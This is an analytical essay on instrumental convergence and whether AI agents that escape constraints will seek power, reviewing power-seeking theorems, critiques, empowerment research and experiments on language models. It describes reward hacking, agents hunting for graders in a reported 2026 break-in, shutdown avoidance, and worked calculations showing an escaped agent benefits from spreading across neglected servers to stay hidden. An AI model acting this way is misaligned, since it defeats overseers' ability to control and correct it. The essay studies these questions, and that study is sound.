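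Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training algorithms tend to be more retargetable. They speculate that, once these algorithms are good enough, most reward functions will produce agents that seek power in the real world. In their view, the reinforcement learning agents of 2022 weren't dangerous in this way because they couldn't learn such complicated sequences of actions.

This prediction depends on whether the parameter scores moves or outcomes. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If the parameter scores the five available moves and the agent picks the highest-scoring one, it will choose something other than the ladder four times out of five, and die. The agent tends to survive only if the parameter scores the eventual outcomes.

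The developers' choice of parameter also matters, because the theorem counts possible reward functions, whereas developers pick one, usually by trying several and keeping what works. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world. "Power-seeking" also somewhat overstates what they prove, because the term covers an agent that picks one of Pac-Man's three endings at random. This agent has no goals, but it usually stays alive because two of the three endings require it.

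### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that an agent learns a goal and that training limits which goal it can be. They illustrate this with CoinRun, a game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In every training level the coin was at the far end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both consistent with the agent's training. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

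Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goals as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Their argument then has five steps:

1. The agent has learned one of these goals, and each is equally likely.
2. It enters a new situation from which it can't reach any state it visited in training. It can shut down or do something else.
3. The rewards of states it has never visited made no difference in training. Reshuffling them therefore gives another goal that fits the training just as well.
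4. Suppose the agent's goal favours shutting down. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent could keep revisiting. The agent would collect the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other repeatedly, so after the swap it does better by staying on.
5. If there are $n$ states like this, there are $n$ different swaps. For every goal that favours shutdown, at least $n$ others favour avoiding it.

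At least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, the same fraction as for the cleaning robot. If the robot's owner trained it in one building and then moved it to another where it could park in any of three rooms, at least 75 per cent of the goals that fitted its training would lead it to avoid shutdown.

The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how many states count towards $n$. A state counts only if the agent's discounted number of visits to it would be more than one. If the agent needs $d$ steps to reach a state and can then stay there, that number is

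$$\gamma^{d-1}\left(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots\right)=\frac{\gamma^{d-1}}{1-\gamma}$$

When $\gamma$ is 0.5, only states one step away count. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, states up to 22 steps away count, and when it is 0.99, the limit is 459 steps.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no state has a negative reward. Without this assumption, an agent that expected only negative rewards from continuing to run would have a reason to shut down.

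*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, describes the result as replacing one idealisation, optimality, with another, compatibility with training. This description may be too generous, because the proof still assumes that the agent takes the best action for whichever goal it has learned. Tarsney objects more generally that theorems of this kind give only limited support to Bostrom's claim about a wide range of goals and situations if they need substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or surroundings.

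The most doubtful assumption is that every compatible goal is equally likely. Most of these goals fit the training levels but assign arbitrary values to every new screen, so an agent with a typical one would move around a new level with no obvious purpose. The real CoinRun agent ran to the end of new levels, much as it had in training. It had learned the wrong goal, but its consistent behaviour suggests that training favours simple goals. CoinRun is good evidence that training can produce unintended goals, but it is also evidence against the assumption that leads to $n/(n+1)$.

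### Helping and robbing an old lady

Thorstad thinks that counting reshuffled goals is little evidence of which goals an agent will learn. Suppose he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if the two values were swapped, but that is little reason to expect him to have learned the swapped values.

Thorstad then adds blackmailing her, at −150, and murdering her, at −500. He now commits a crime under 75 per cent of the ways to assign the four numbers to the four acts, the same share as for the cleaning robot with three rooms. But nobody would conclude that Thorstad had a 75 per cent chance of growing up to be a criminal, or that adding more crimes to the list would raise that chance. He allows that some people may have had the swapped values, but says that he lacks them "by more than the grace of God".

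To use the count as a prediction, its defenders have to claim that an agent could easily have ended up with the reshuffled values, perhaps through a slightly different design or training environment. Thorstad finds this implausible for an intelligent, reasonably trained agent that can learn values, even imperfectly. He argues that a superintelligence would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity.

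He seems right that the number of bad options isn't evidence about which values an agent has. But he has better grounds for confidence about his own values than about a superintelligence. We know a lot about how decently raised people turn out, and much less about how AI systems turn out after training.

### Turner's later view

Turner now agrees that his theorems have little bearing on AI risk. He had treated them as a warning in his doctoral dissertation (Turner, 2022), whose abstract says that because most goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction". In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post about the theorems, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment".

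His main complaint is that the theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In the training methods he has in mind, reward mostly controls how strongly each update changes the network, so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The network's behaviour depends on the habits these updates build up. Nothing in the method guarantees that the network will pursue reward, or any other goal its developers could write down as a reward function.

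Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, says he misdirected thousands of hours to proving theorems about power-seeking. He also rejects a related argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims while it plans to gain power. The argument's premise is that far more goals would lead an AI to scheme than to behave honestly. Turner borrows a comparison with a network that researchers trained to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of 100 million possible problems. Nearly every function that fits those examples gets most of the other problems wrong, so by the same reasoning the network should fail on new problems, but networks trained like this can learn to add. If this comparison is sound, it also undermines Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that every compatible goal is equally likely.

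One commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* objected that the people best known for this kind of argument had never meant to count functions. Another argued that programs like AlphaGo, which look ahead through possible moves, do aim at reward directly, though Turner disputes this even for AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor.

Turner's claim did not cover systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents, and the most important exchange was about this exception. A commenter asked about training an AI for an extremely long time, judging it by results, until it learned to pursue specific outcomes in all sorts of circumstances. Turner answered that this "could be a very bad idea" and that the resulting agency "might be broadly scoped", although he didn't think it would obviously lead to doom. The exception matters more now that companies train and sell agents that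 carry out long tasks. Turner was also still worried about people giving AI agents large-scale projects, governments misusing AI, and AI concentrating power and wealth.

### When training goes wrong

Another argument for expecting dangerous goals, which Thorstad calls the argument from misalignment, doesn't depend on counting them. On this argument, developers will deploy many misaligned systems because training often fails to instil the goals they intend, and these systems would be likely to seek enough power to disempower people.

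Sometimes the reward doesn't match what the developers wanted. In one simulation, an agent rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering the plants. Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test more treatments at once.

An agent trained with a correct reward can still learn a goal that works only in training, as in CoinRun. One agent learned to open chests with keys in levels where keys were scarce and so worth collecting. In levels full of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, which had learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, cut down every tree when placed where they were scarce.

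*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason why more training might not correct such failures. A capable system with broad, misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise misbehaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high reward, which would reinforce the goals that motivated it. The system would seek power more directly only once it recognised that training was over.

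Thorstad thinks such failures fall well short of dangerous misalignment, partly because the tomato and chest agents were simple and had trained in few situations. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of situations. A language model trained on text about nearly every subject can generate an explanation of why it is pointless to collect keys and ignore the chests.

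If the system in the 2022 argument is possible, though, broad training isn't enough, because a system that understands exactly what its trainers want is better at giving it to them, whatever its own goals are. But the argument starts with a system that already has broad, misaligned goals, and Thorstad asks why we should expect training to produce one.

### Agents that understand instructions

Language models provide the best reason to think that the classic failures won't happen. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) discusses language agents, programs that repeatedly call a language model to decide what to do. A language agent stores its goals as ordinary sentences that people can read. It behaves as if it had beliefs and desires, and it makes plans to satisfy those desires given its beliefs.

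They argue that this design helps with three problems. Developers can describe a goal in words instead of capturing it in a reward formula. The agent is less likely to learn "reach the end" by mistake if its instructions tell it to reach the coin. People can check what it is doing by reading its goals and plans. They think the rise of language agents should lower our estimate of the chance of catastrophe from misaligned advanced AI by about a factor of ten. This claim covers only people losing control of an AI, which Kirk-Giannini, in a later reply to a critic, distinguishes from harm that people cause by misusing one.

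Thorstad tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It suggested sensible strategies and refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Unlike Russell's imaginary machine, the model clearly understood that Thorstad wouldn't want a cure by any means.

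Answering a question about a plan is different from acting while trying to complete a task. A landlord could explain well why it is wrong to cheat a tenant and still cheat her. A better test is to observe what language agents do when breaking the rules would help them succeed.

A July 2026 incident, in which AI agents broke into servers at the AI company Hugging Face, provides some evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used AI to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. According to MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), 97 were looking for the source code of the grader, the program that scores an agent's work, or for information about it. These modern language agents were able to read instructions. Their apparent motive closely resembles the tomato agent's, since inspecting a grader can help an agent score well without doing the work the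 score is supposed to measure.

The sample covers one incident and one hour, so we can't infer from it how often agents behave like this, but it does show a gap in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument. A language agent's goals may be written in plain English, but its actions come from a neural network, which developers often train by scoring its results. If training has rewarded the network for getting a high score by any means, the agent may keep doing so regardless of its written goal. Thorstad can still object that looking for a grader is far from disempowering humanity.

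### Goals that give less reason to seek power

How much risk an agent will take to gain power also depends on its goal. An agent that is already likely to achieve its goal will take only small risks. If the baker only wants to sell 100 loaves tomorrow and will almost certainly do so, she has little reason to steal flour, because it could hardly improve her chances and an arrest would ruin them.

A goal that an agent can fully achieve is therefore safest when the agent expects to achieve it by ordinary means. Passing a test is such a goal, but an agent that can't pass honestly may have a strong reason to look for the grader. An agent that chooses at random among all the plans that are good enough may also pick one that involves taking resources, because nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

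A short horizon helps when gaining power takes time. Suppose building a second oven would cost the baker ten loaves a day for 30 days, and the oven would then let her bake five extra loaves a day. If she cares equally about each of the next $T$ days and not at all about the days after that, she should build it only if

$$5(T-30) > 10 \times 30$$

which means that $T$ must be more than 90 days. An agent that cares only about this week's bread has no reason to start.

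Steep discounting has a similar effect without a fixed deadline. If the baker has a discount factor of $\gamma$ per day, the oven is worth building only if

$$5\gamma^{30} > 10\left(1-\gamma^{30}\right)$$

This requires $\gamma$ to be above about 0.987. At 0.98 she would not build the oven, and a loaf a year from now would be worth less than a thousandth of a loaf today.

These protections are weaker for software, which can sometimes gain power very quickly. An agent can copy a password in under a second, so even one that cares only about the next hour may have a reason to do so. Developers also have commercial reasons to want agents that can manage projects lasting weeks or months, and such agents need to care about results at least that far ahead.

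Rules that the agent values work differently, because they can hold even when breaking them would benefit the agent. Developers want to redirect an agent to almost any task without any of those tasks leading it to steal. In Turner and Tadepalli's framework, an agent that would refuse to steal no matter what goal it was given isn't retargetable towards stealing, just as DQN isn't retargetable towards leaving the first room. DQN stays because it is incapable of leaving, whereas this agent could steal but refuses to. So a more capable agent need not be more retargetable in every respect, as long as its rules remain in force when its task changes.

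They also have to carry over to situations the trainers didn't think of, which is where the CoinRun agent failed. An agent might learn in training never to take money from a till, and still use a password that someone had left in a public file.

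## What changes when an agent leaves a constraint

The escape claim predicts that an agent that gets past a barrier, for example by logging in with someone else's password, will then tend to seek control over resources. How plausible this is depends partly on the kind of barrier, because removing a lock, a penalty or a scruple has different effects.

### Locks, penalties and scruples

The lock on the baker's kitchen limits what she can do at night. Once she has a key, she can still do everything she could do before, and she can also bake at midnight or open the landlord's till. If $A$ is the set of things she could do without the key and $B$ is what the key adds, then

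$$\max_{a \in A \cup B} \mathrm{EU}(a) \;\ge\; \max_{a \in A} \mathrm{EU}(a)$$

where EU is expected utility. The extra options can't make her worse off by her own estimate, which is the idea behind Tarsney's result about positions that include all the options of another. But she will behave differently only if something in $B$ is better than the best thing in $A$. If she would rather be asleep at midnight, the key stays on its hook.

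An agent that leaves a constraint can also lose some of its old options. A baker who steals the key may lose her lease. An AI system that copies itself off its developer's servers loses the computers it was running on, the people who kept them working and whatever trust it had earned. It then has $B$ but only part of $A$, and it may be worse off than before.

A penalty, by contrast, leaves an act possible but lowers its expected value. The baker rated an ordinary night at 100 points, a successful theft at 140 and a night at the police station at 0. With even odds of being caught, theft averaged 70, so she baked. If the police leave town, the worst outcome is that the landlord takes his money back and she loses some baking time, which she rates at 80. Theft at the same odds now averages 110, and she already had the key and a use for the money, so she steals from the till unless she objects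 to stealing.

That objection to stealing is a scruple, a rule within her own goals. If she stops minding theft, her goals have changed, and instrumental convergence can't predict the new ones because it takes final goals as given. She might keep all her other scruples, or she might also lose interest in bread. To find out, we would have to know how she came by her goals, which for an AI system means studying its training. Once the new goals are settled, the thesis applies to them as it does to any others.

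People use the word "escape" for the loss of different kinds of constraint. A program that finds a hole in a firewall has got past a lock. A program running on a machine whose logs nobody reads has escaped a penalty, even if all the locks still hold. A user who jailbreaks a language model, by talking it out of its refusals, removes something like a scruple for the length of a conversation, but the model can still do only what its tools allow.

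In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith (2025) divides safety measures along similar lines. Option control shapes what an agent can do and what its actions lead to, so it covers both locks and penalties. Motivation control shapes what the agent wants. He points out that people prevent crime both by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong. An agent that escapes option control still has whatever motivations it had, so escape is most worrying when only the locks and penalties kept it from misbehaving.

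### What "tend to" could mean

There are at least three ways to read the escape claim:

- **New drive:** leaving gives the agent a desire for resources that it didn't have before.
- **Opportunity:** the agent already had a reason to want resources, and leaving lets it act on that reason.
- **Evidence:** agents that leave were more likely to want resources in the first place.

Instrumental convergence supports the opportunity reading. If a wide range of goals give agents a reason to want resources, agents with those goals have that reason even while they are constrained, and leaving the constraint lets some of them act on it. How many of them would act depends on how strong the thesis is. Thorstad concludes that none of its leading defences establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that AI will disempower humanity.

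The thesis doesn't support the new-drive reading, since none of its arguments or theorems make an agent's final goals depend on whether it is constrained. The reading could still be true of some systems for other reasons. Carlsmith mentions that an AI might come to value power for its own sake if power was useful during training and training reinforced seeking it. He sets this case aside because it depends on specific guesses about how AI systems acquire their motivations, whereas the usual argument is about what most goals have in common. Even in this case, the drive would come from training, and the agent would have it before it left. The closest case to a drive that begins with leaving would be an agent that kept learning after it left and repeatedly found it useful to take resources.

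The evidence reading doesn't require leaving to have any effect on the agent at all. Suppose 10 per cent of agents have open-ended goals, meaning goals that more resources would always serve. Half of these agents leave their test environment when they get the chance, and so do 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 agents, 50 of the 100 with open-ended goals will leave, and 45 of the other 900. The share of leavers with open-ended goals is

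$$\frac{50}{50+45} \approx 0.53$$

or about 53 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of all agents.

Suppose that 60 per cent of these agents with open-ended goals seek control over resources once they are outside their constraints, and 2 per cent of the others do. About 31 of the 95 leavers, or about a third, will then seek it. If the developers had released all 1,000 agents, 78 would have sought it, or about 8 per cent. Someone who studied only the leavers would find a strong link between escaping and seeking resources, even though escaping hadn't changed any agent's goals.

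The strength of this evidence depends on how much the two groups differ in how often they leave. Suppose the environment has such a large hole that 40 per cent of the ordinary agents, or 360, leave through it in the course of their work. Only 12 per cent of all leavers then have open-ended goals, barely more than in the population as a whole, so following a broken link out of the environment tells us very little about an agent's goals. Spending hours working on a lock would be better evidence, although an agent with a limited task might be just as persistent if the lock kept it from finishing.

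Carlsmith notes, in a discussion of how AI systems might coordinate, that copies of one model have the same network and usually much the same goals. So if one copy's escape is a reason to suspect that it has open-ended goals, it is also a reason to suspect that the copies that stayed have them. Catching the escaped copy and fixing the constraint it got past wouldn't address the suspicion about the others.

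### Where the prediction can fail

On the opportunity reading, three things have to be true before we can expect a particular agent to seek resources after leaving:

1. Its goal is still unfinished.
2. More resources would help with what remains.
3. The help is worth more than the cost and risk of getting the resources.

Leaving a constraint may complete an agent's goal, if leaving was the goal. Suppose a company wants to know whether a machine is sealed off from the internet, so it asks an agent on that machine to try to load a web page. Once the page loads, the agent has achieved its goal. It might load the page again to make sure, as Bostrom's paperclip-counting agent would recount its paperclips, but it already has the resources to do that.

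The second premise fails for an agent that leaves its environment to copy the answers to a test. Its goal is unfinished because it still has to write the answers down, but a thousand more computers wouldn't help with that. Sometimes resources would help, but there is no time to use them. Carlsmith's example is an AI with ten minutes left on a coding task. Extra computing power would be useful in principle, but the ten minutes might be over before the AI could hack into it.

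An agent can also be better off without a second machine even when its goal is unfinished and the machine would be useful. Perhaps the machine would let it finish an hour sooner, but renting it would set off a billing alert and the agent's owners would shut the agent down.

These premises are about which choice would be best for an agent, but an agent can fail to notice its best choice. Carlsmith compares this to a sociopath who feels no guilt and could profit by robbing his elderly neighbour, but never thinks of it. He finds it worrying to depend on such an oversight in a superintelligence. It is more ordinary in weaker systems, since plenty of agents presumably never consider a plan that would have served them well.

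Using a resource is also different from controlling it. An agent might run a calculation on somebody's idle computer for an hour and then stop using it. All three premises would be true of that agent, but to predict that it would keep the computer, we would need a reason why keeping it was better than borrowing it.

The most plausible reason is that the agent can't go back. A program has to run on some machine, and one that has left its owner's servers for good has to find another and keep control of it. Leaving therefore creates a need that the owner used to meet, as well as letting the agent act on an old incentive. The agent's final goals haven't changed, so this isn't a new drive in the sense above. It is the usual argument about survival, applied to an agent that now has to secure its own hardware and power. The argument doesn't establish how much the agent needs, since continuing to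 run on one server takes far less than controlling a data centre.

### When taking resources pays

We can put numbers on the third premise. An agent is outside its environment and has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its task with what it already has. Taking over some extra machines would raise that to 97 per cent. Doing so takes effort worth 0.02, on a scale where success is worth 1 and failure 0. If someone catches the agent taking the machines, it fails. Let $q$ be the chance of that. Taking the machines is the better choice if

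$$0.97(1-q) - 0.02 > 0.90$$

which requires

$$q < 1 - \frac{0.92}{0.97} \approx 0.05$$

So the agent should take the machines only if its chance of being caught is below about 5 per cent. If its chance of success without them were 30 per cent, 0.92 would become 0.32, and the agent would do better to take them at any chance of being caught below about 67 per cent.

A scruple against taking the machines would further reduce the value of taking them. The table shows the highest risk at which taking them is worthwhile, for an agent without this scruple and for one whose scruple reduces the value by 0.05 on the same scale.

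| Chance of success without the machines | No scruple | Scruple worth 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 0% |
| 60% | 36% | 31% |
| 30% | 67% | 62% |

A mild scruple about leaving a constraint is enough to stop an agent that was doing well anyway, because it would gain nothing by leaving even if it were sure to get away with it. The same scruple makes little difference if the agent was likely to fail.

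This counts against the escape claim. An agent is most likely to leave its environment when its chance of success inside is low. Suppose that chance is 30 per cent, and outside the agent finds a file that raises it to 90 per cent. The agent had a strong reason to leave, but it now has only a weak reason to take anything more, because the file has moved it from the bottom row of the table to the top one.

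Pursuit can reverse the result. Suppose an agent at large has a 20 per cent chance of being found and stopped before it finishes, even if it takes nothing. Its prospects are then

$$0.80 \times 0.90 = 0.72$$

If spreading itself over more machines made it harder to find, and cut that chance to 10 per cent, its prospects would rise to

$$0.90 \times 0.97 - 0.02 \approx 0.85$$

Once an agent has left its constraint, taking over machines would easily be worthwhile, and most of the benefit would come from staying hidden. The prediction that the agent will seek resources therefore depends a good deal on whether taking them draws attention to it or helps it avoid attention. A large bill for computing power would probably draw attention, but a few copies on neglected servers might not.

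### Easy and non-easy opportunities

In the appendix to his essay, Carlsmith calls an attempt to seek power easy if it is very likely to succeed, and non-easy if its chance of success is real but not high. Saying what an AI "can" do tends to hide this difference. Many people could rob their local drug store and might well get away with it, but that chance is too low to make the attempt worthwhile. If taking the machines in the example above were easy, $q$ would be close to zero, and even the agent that already had a 90 per cent chance of success would take them for a gain of 0.05.

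Carlsmith treats how easily an agent could gain power as separate from how many routes to power it has. The distinction matters because an agent may object to some routes and not others. A single prohibition therefore gives weak protection against a very capable agent. If its developers make it averse to lying, it may look for a plan that misleads people without quite meeting its own definition of a lie. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. Carlsmith suspects that the problem may be easier in practice if developers have good control over what the agent is averse to. They could then make it averse to manipulating people, to hacking, to anything its users would object to, and to takeover itself, and few routes to power would avoid all of those.

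His distinction between easy and non-easy opportunities matters after an escape, because getting past one barrier makes the next step possible but may not make it easy. The baker's key opens the kitchen and perhaps the till, but not the bank. Suppose an agent that has left its test environment must get past five more barriers to control a large data centre, and has an 80 per cent chance at each. If the chances are independent, it will get through all five only about 33 per cent of the time, since $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$, so an agent with something to lose by failing may well stop after the first.

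But the barriers may not be independent. A password from the first machine might open the next three, which would make the agent's chances much higher than the product of the separate probabilities. Carlsmith makes a related distinction between local and global vulnerability. People are locally vulnerable if an AI could get away with some particular misconduct, such as manipulating its own training, without being in a position to escape or take over. They are globally vulnerable if a failure of their safeguards could let AI systems take control. An agent that leaves a test environment has exploited a local vulnerability. Whether it can get further depends on how the machines outside are connected and guarded.

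How much an agent would gain by leaving a constraint also depends on the conditions it would face afterward. Stolen computing power is worth less to an agent that must keep hiding, or that must share it with other AI systems whose help it needed. These conditions reduce the value of success even when success is nearly certain.

### Agents that only want options

All the agents discussed so far want resources as a means to something else. Researchers have also designed agents that have no task and only try to keep their options open. If even these agents seek resources and resist confinement, that might seem to support the escape claim regardless of an agent's goals.

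The best-developed measure of this kind is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It treats the link between an agent's actions and what it later observes as a communication channel, and asks how much information the agent could send through it:

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(A)} I(A;O)$$

Here $A$ is the agent's sequence of actions, $O$ is what it observes afterwards, and $I(A;O)$ is their mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the actions would tell you about the observation. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, explains that this combines variety with control, as we can see by writing the mutual information as

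$$I(A;O) = H(O) - H(O \mid A)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is large when many different things could happen. The second is large when they could happen whatever the agent did, and it counts against empowerment.

Suppose an agent can reach either of two rooms, and always ends up in the one it chooses. Its empowerment is $\log_2 2$, or 1 bit. If it gets a key and can reach eight rooms, it has 3 bits. But if the newly opened door leads to a slide that drops it in one of the eight rooms at random, it has no control over where it ends up after going through that door, so its empowerment there is 0 bits. An agent that maximised empowerment would want the key and avoid the slide.

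This agent would leave a bare cell if it could, but it might stay in a well-equipped one. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such an agent could stay in a fairly small area if it can switch between many states there. A panel of ten light switches has 1,024 settings, or 10 bits, so the agent with the key would give up access to all eight rooms to stay at the panel.

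In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) were the first to show that maximising empowerment leads to gathering resources and surviving in a large, open-ended world. They trained two policies together. One learns a repertoire of skills with recognisably different results, and the more skills it can carry out from a state, the higher that state's estimated empowerment. The other learns to reach states with high estimates. They tested this in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft with 17 possible actions, where the agent can collect materials, make things, eat, drink and fight. Without any reward for doing so, their agents gathered resources, made and used tools, and built houses at night, when enemies appear.

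These results are good evidence that a preference for options can lead an agent to gather resources, but they depend on which options the researchers count. Ji and colleagues measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory, the items it carries. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent seeking control over those might learn to make itself ill. They acknowledge that without some restriction an agent may increase its empowerment by manipulating variables that it can control but that mean nothing, as it might with the light switches. However, an agent maximizing control over its inventory will naturally collect items. The houses are more interesting because a house isn't in the inventory and presumably helps by keeping the agent alive to collect more.

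*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) analyses Self-AIXI, a theoretical model of an agent that can learn to act in any environment, and interprets one term in its mathematics as a form of empowerment. It concludes that power-seeking can come from the usefulness of power for other ends, but also from a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep many actions available. It warns that this drive could lead an AI scientist motivated purely by curiosity to seek power.

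If some agents value options for their own sake, that is a reason to worry about them, but it isn't an instance of instrumental convergence. Valuing options in this way is a particular final goal, and we can't infer from these agents' behaviour what an agent with a different goal would do. Their behaviour also fits the opportunity reading of the escape claim. Such an agent already wanted more options while it was constrained, and it takes more after it leaves the constraint because more are available.

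### A particle in a box

The claim that intelligent systems resist confinement by their nature comes from work on a similar measure. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, a physicist and a mathematician, imagined a force that pushes a system towards whatever state leaves it the greatest variety of possible futures. They define it as

$$F = T_c \, \nabla S_c(X,\tau)$$

The quantity $S_c(X,\tau)$ is the entropy of the paths that the system could follow from state $X$ over a period $\tau$. The gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in which this entropy rises fastest, and $T_c$ sets the strength of the force. Unlike empowerment, this entropy includes variety that the system doesn't control, so random jolts add to it.

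"Causal Entropic Forces" simulates the force in four simple systems, none of which was given a goal. A particle in a box moved to the centre, as far as possible from the walls. A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and balanced it, a position from which the pole can easily go anywhere. In a puzzle modelled on tests of tool use in animals, a disc that was too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc stuck inside. In the fourth system, two discs pulled both ends of a string at the same time, which brought an object within reach.

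Wissner-Gross discussed the confinement of AI in an interview for io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, though not in the paper. He said the theory predicts that AIs "may be fundamentally antithetical to being boxed". He suggested that intelligence might emerge from the effort to control as many futures as possible, whereas people expect a machine to become intelligent first and then try to take over the world. As an early example, he described a simulated agent on a pogo stick that found a pattern of pushes that broke the simulation, and he compared this to an AI trying to break out of a box. He also said that such systems can end up cooperating if cooperation gives them more possible futures, but that he had no general answer to whether a superintelligence of this kind would be friendly.

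The pogo stick is a weak example of an escape. The agent was increasing the number of simulated futures it could reach, and a fault in the simulated physics evidently let it reach more. Nothing suggests that it could represent a world outside the program or would have had any use for one. The one literal box in the published simulations also fits the prediction poorly, since the particle settles in the middle of it. That box has no door, though. A door onto a larger space would probably attract the particle, but only if the particle could get there within its time horizon $\tau$.

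A more technical objection is that the force may not exist in the simplest examples. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, points out that the entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainty that each step adds. In the published examples, the random jolts are equally strong everywhere, so each step adds the same amount wherever the particle is. The total is therefore the same from every starting point, and there is no direction in which it rises. Walls that absorbed the particle could change this, but the particle bounces off these walls. Kappen concludes that the theory as stated can't explain why the particle moves to the centre or why the cart balances the pole. He allows that it might explain the two puzzles with discs if part of the system is hidden, but the paper doesn't mention that condition.

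Other critics doubted that the simulations had much to do with intelligence. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces* noted that the discs become a "hand", a "tool" and a piece of "food" only when somebody labels them after the simulation has run. For a real animal, much of the intelligence would lie in choosing which quantity to maximise to get the food. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis complained in the *New Yorker* that the physics was made up, because real particles don't behave like this. The science writer Philip Ball answered in *Stuck in the middle again* (2013) that physicists often learn something by asking what would follow from an invented law. He found the paper sober and interesting, but was less impressed by a promotional video in which Wissner-Gross's start-up said its software could earn money trading stocks without being told to.

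Neither measure can stand in for an agent's actual goals, but *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) uses causal entropic forces in a way that brings goals back in, by treating open options as a means. On this account, an agent that maximises some utility function will try to increase its own future options and reduce those of competing agents, much as a player does in the board game Othello. This is close to Turner and colleagues' conjecture about resources and has the same limits. Reducing someone else's options makes sense in Othello because one player's gain is the other's loss. But an agent that has left its environment to finish a task may have no opponent, or may have one only because it left.

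## Experiments on self-preservation and resource-seeking in language models

Suppose the baker takes on an apprentice and finds that he has taken the key to the van without asking. He may have needed it to finish his deliveries. He may just like having keys, or have a habit of ignoring notes that say "ask first". He may be imitating films in which apprentices steal vans. Or the note may have been so unclear that he thought it gave him permission. This would be an example of instrumental convergence only if he took the key to finish his deliveries. The baker can't tell from the missing key which explanation is right, but she could learn more by sending him on errands he can do on foot. If he still takes the key, he probably didn't want it for the deliveries.

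In experiments on language models, too, researchers can record that a model avoided shutdown or took extra access, and they can often read the reasoning it wrote down, but they have to infer why it acted as it did.

### Five explanations and what they predict

Omohundro and Bostrom would explain such behaviour by means-end reasoning, in which the model tries to stay on or gain more access only because that helps with its task. If that explanation is right, the model should stop seeking access that doesn't help, and take access more readily when it is unlikely to succeed without it.

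Training might also make a model seek power that serves no further goal. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, thinks that reinforcement learning could do this, as could whatever determines which persona, or character, a model adopts. Taylor is most worried about a model that is very good at tasks with checkable results, such as hacking, but bad at judging whether an action belongs to a workable plan. It might carry out a dangerous step towards taking power even though the plan as a whole had no chance, which a means-end reasoner wouldn't do. The idea, which Taylor illustrates with three scenarios, predicts that such a model will seek control even when control is useless or out of reach.

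A third possibility is that a model learned in training to break any rule that kept it from a high score, including some rules that protect resources and many that don't. This could happen if training rewarded results and didn't always punish shortcuts.

Language models also learn from stories in which machines fight to survive, and a model given a similar scene may just be continuing the story. This could explain the results of early tests. For example, the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023, measured how agents traded ethical behaviour for reward in text-based games, where playing a character is part of the task.

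Finally, the model may have received two instructions that conflict and guessed wrongly which one mattered more.

| Explanation | If the goal changes | If control becomes useless for the task | If the wording changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means-end reasoning | Control-seeking continues for every goal that control helps | It stops | Only wording that changes the goal or the risks matters |
| Control valued for itself | It continues | It continues | Little effect |
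| Learned rule-breaking | It continues wherever it raises the score | The model looks for another shortcut | Little effect, unless obeying the rules counts towards the score |
| Imitation of stories | Little effect | Little effect | A large effect if the scene becomes less dramatic |
| Unclear instructions | It depends on whether the new goal conflicts with another instruction | It stops, because nothing conflicts any more | It stops once the instructions say what comes first |

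More than one of these can be true of the same model, and some results fit several of them. For example, if a model's goal is to follow instructions, telling it that shutdown takes priority over its task changes what that goal requires. A means-end reasoner would then stop resisting, and so would a model that had only been confused.

### Whether the thesis predicts anything

In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) argues that people have defined the thesis so loosely that it may never have made a real prediction about the world, and suspects that nobody can repair the definition. Even the best interpretation Arepo can find predicts AI behaviour poorly. Arepo would replace the thesis with a framework based more on observation, but claims no expertise in the field and calls the essay a work in progress.

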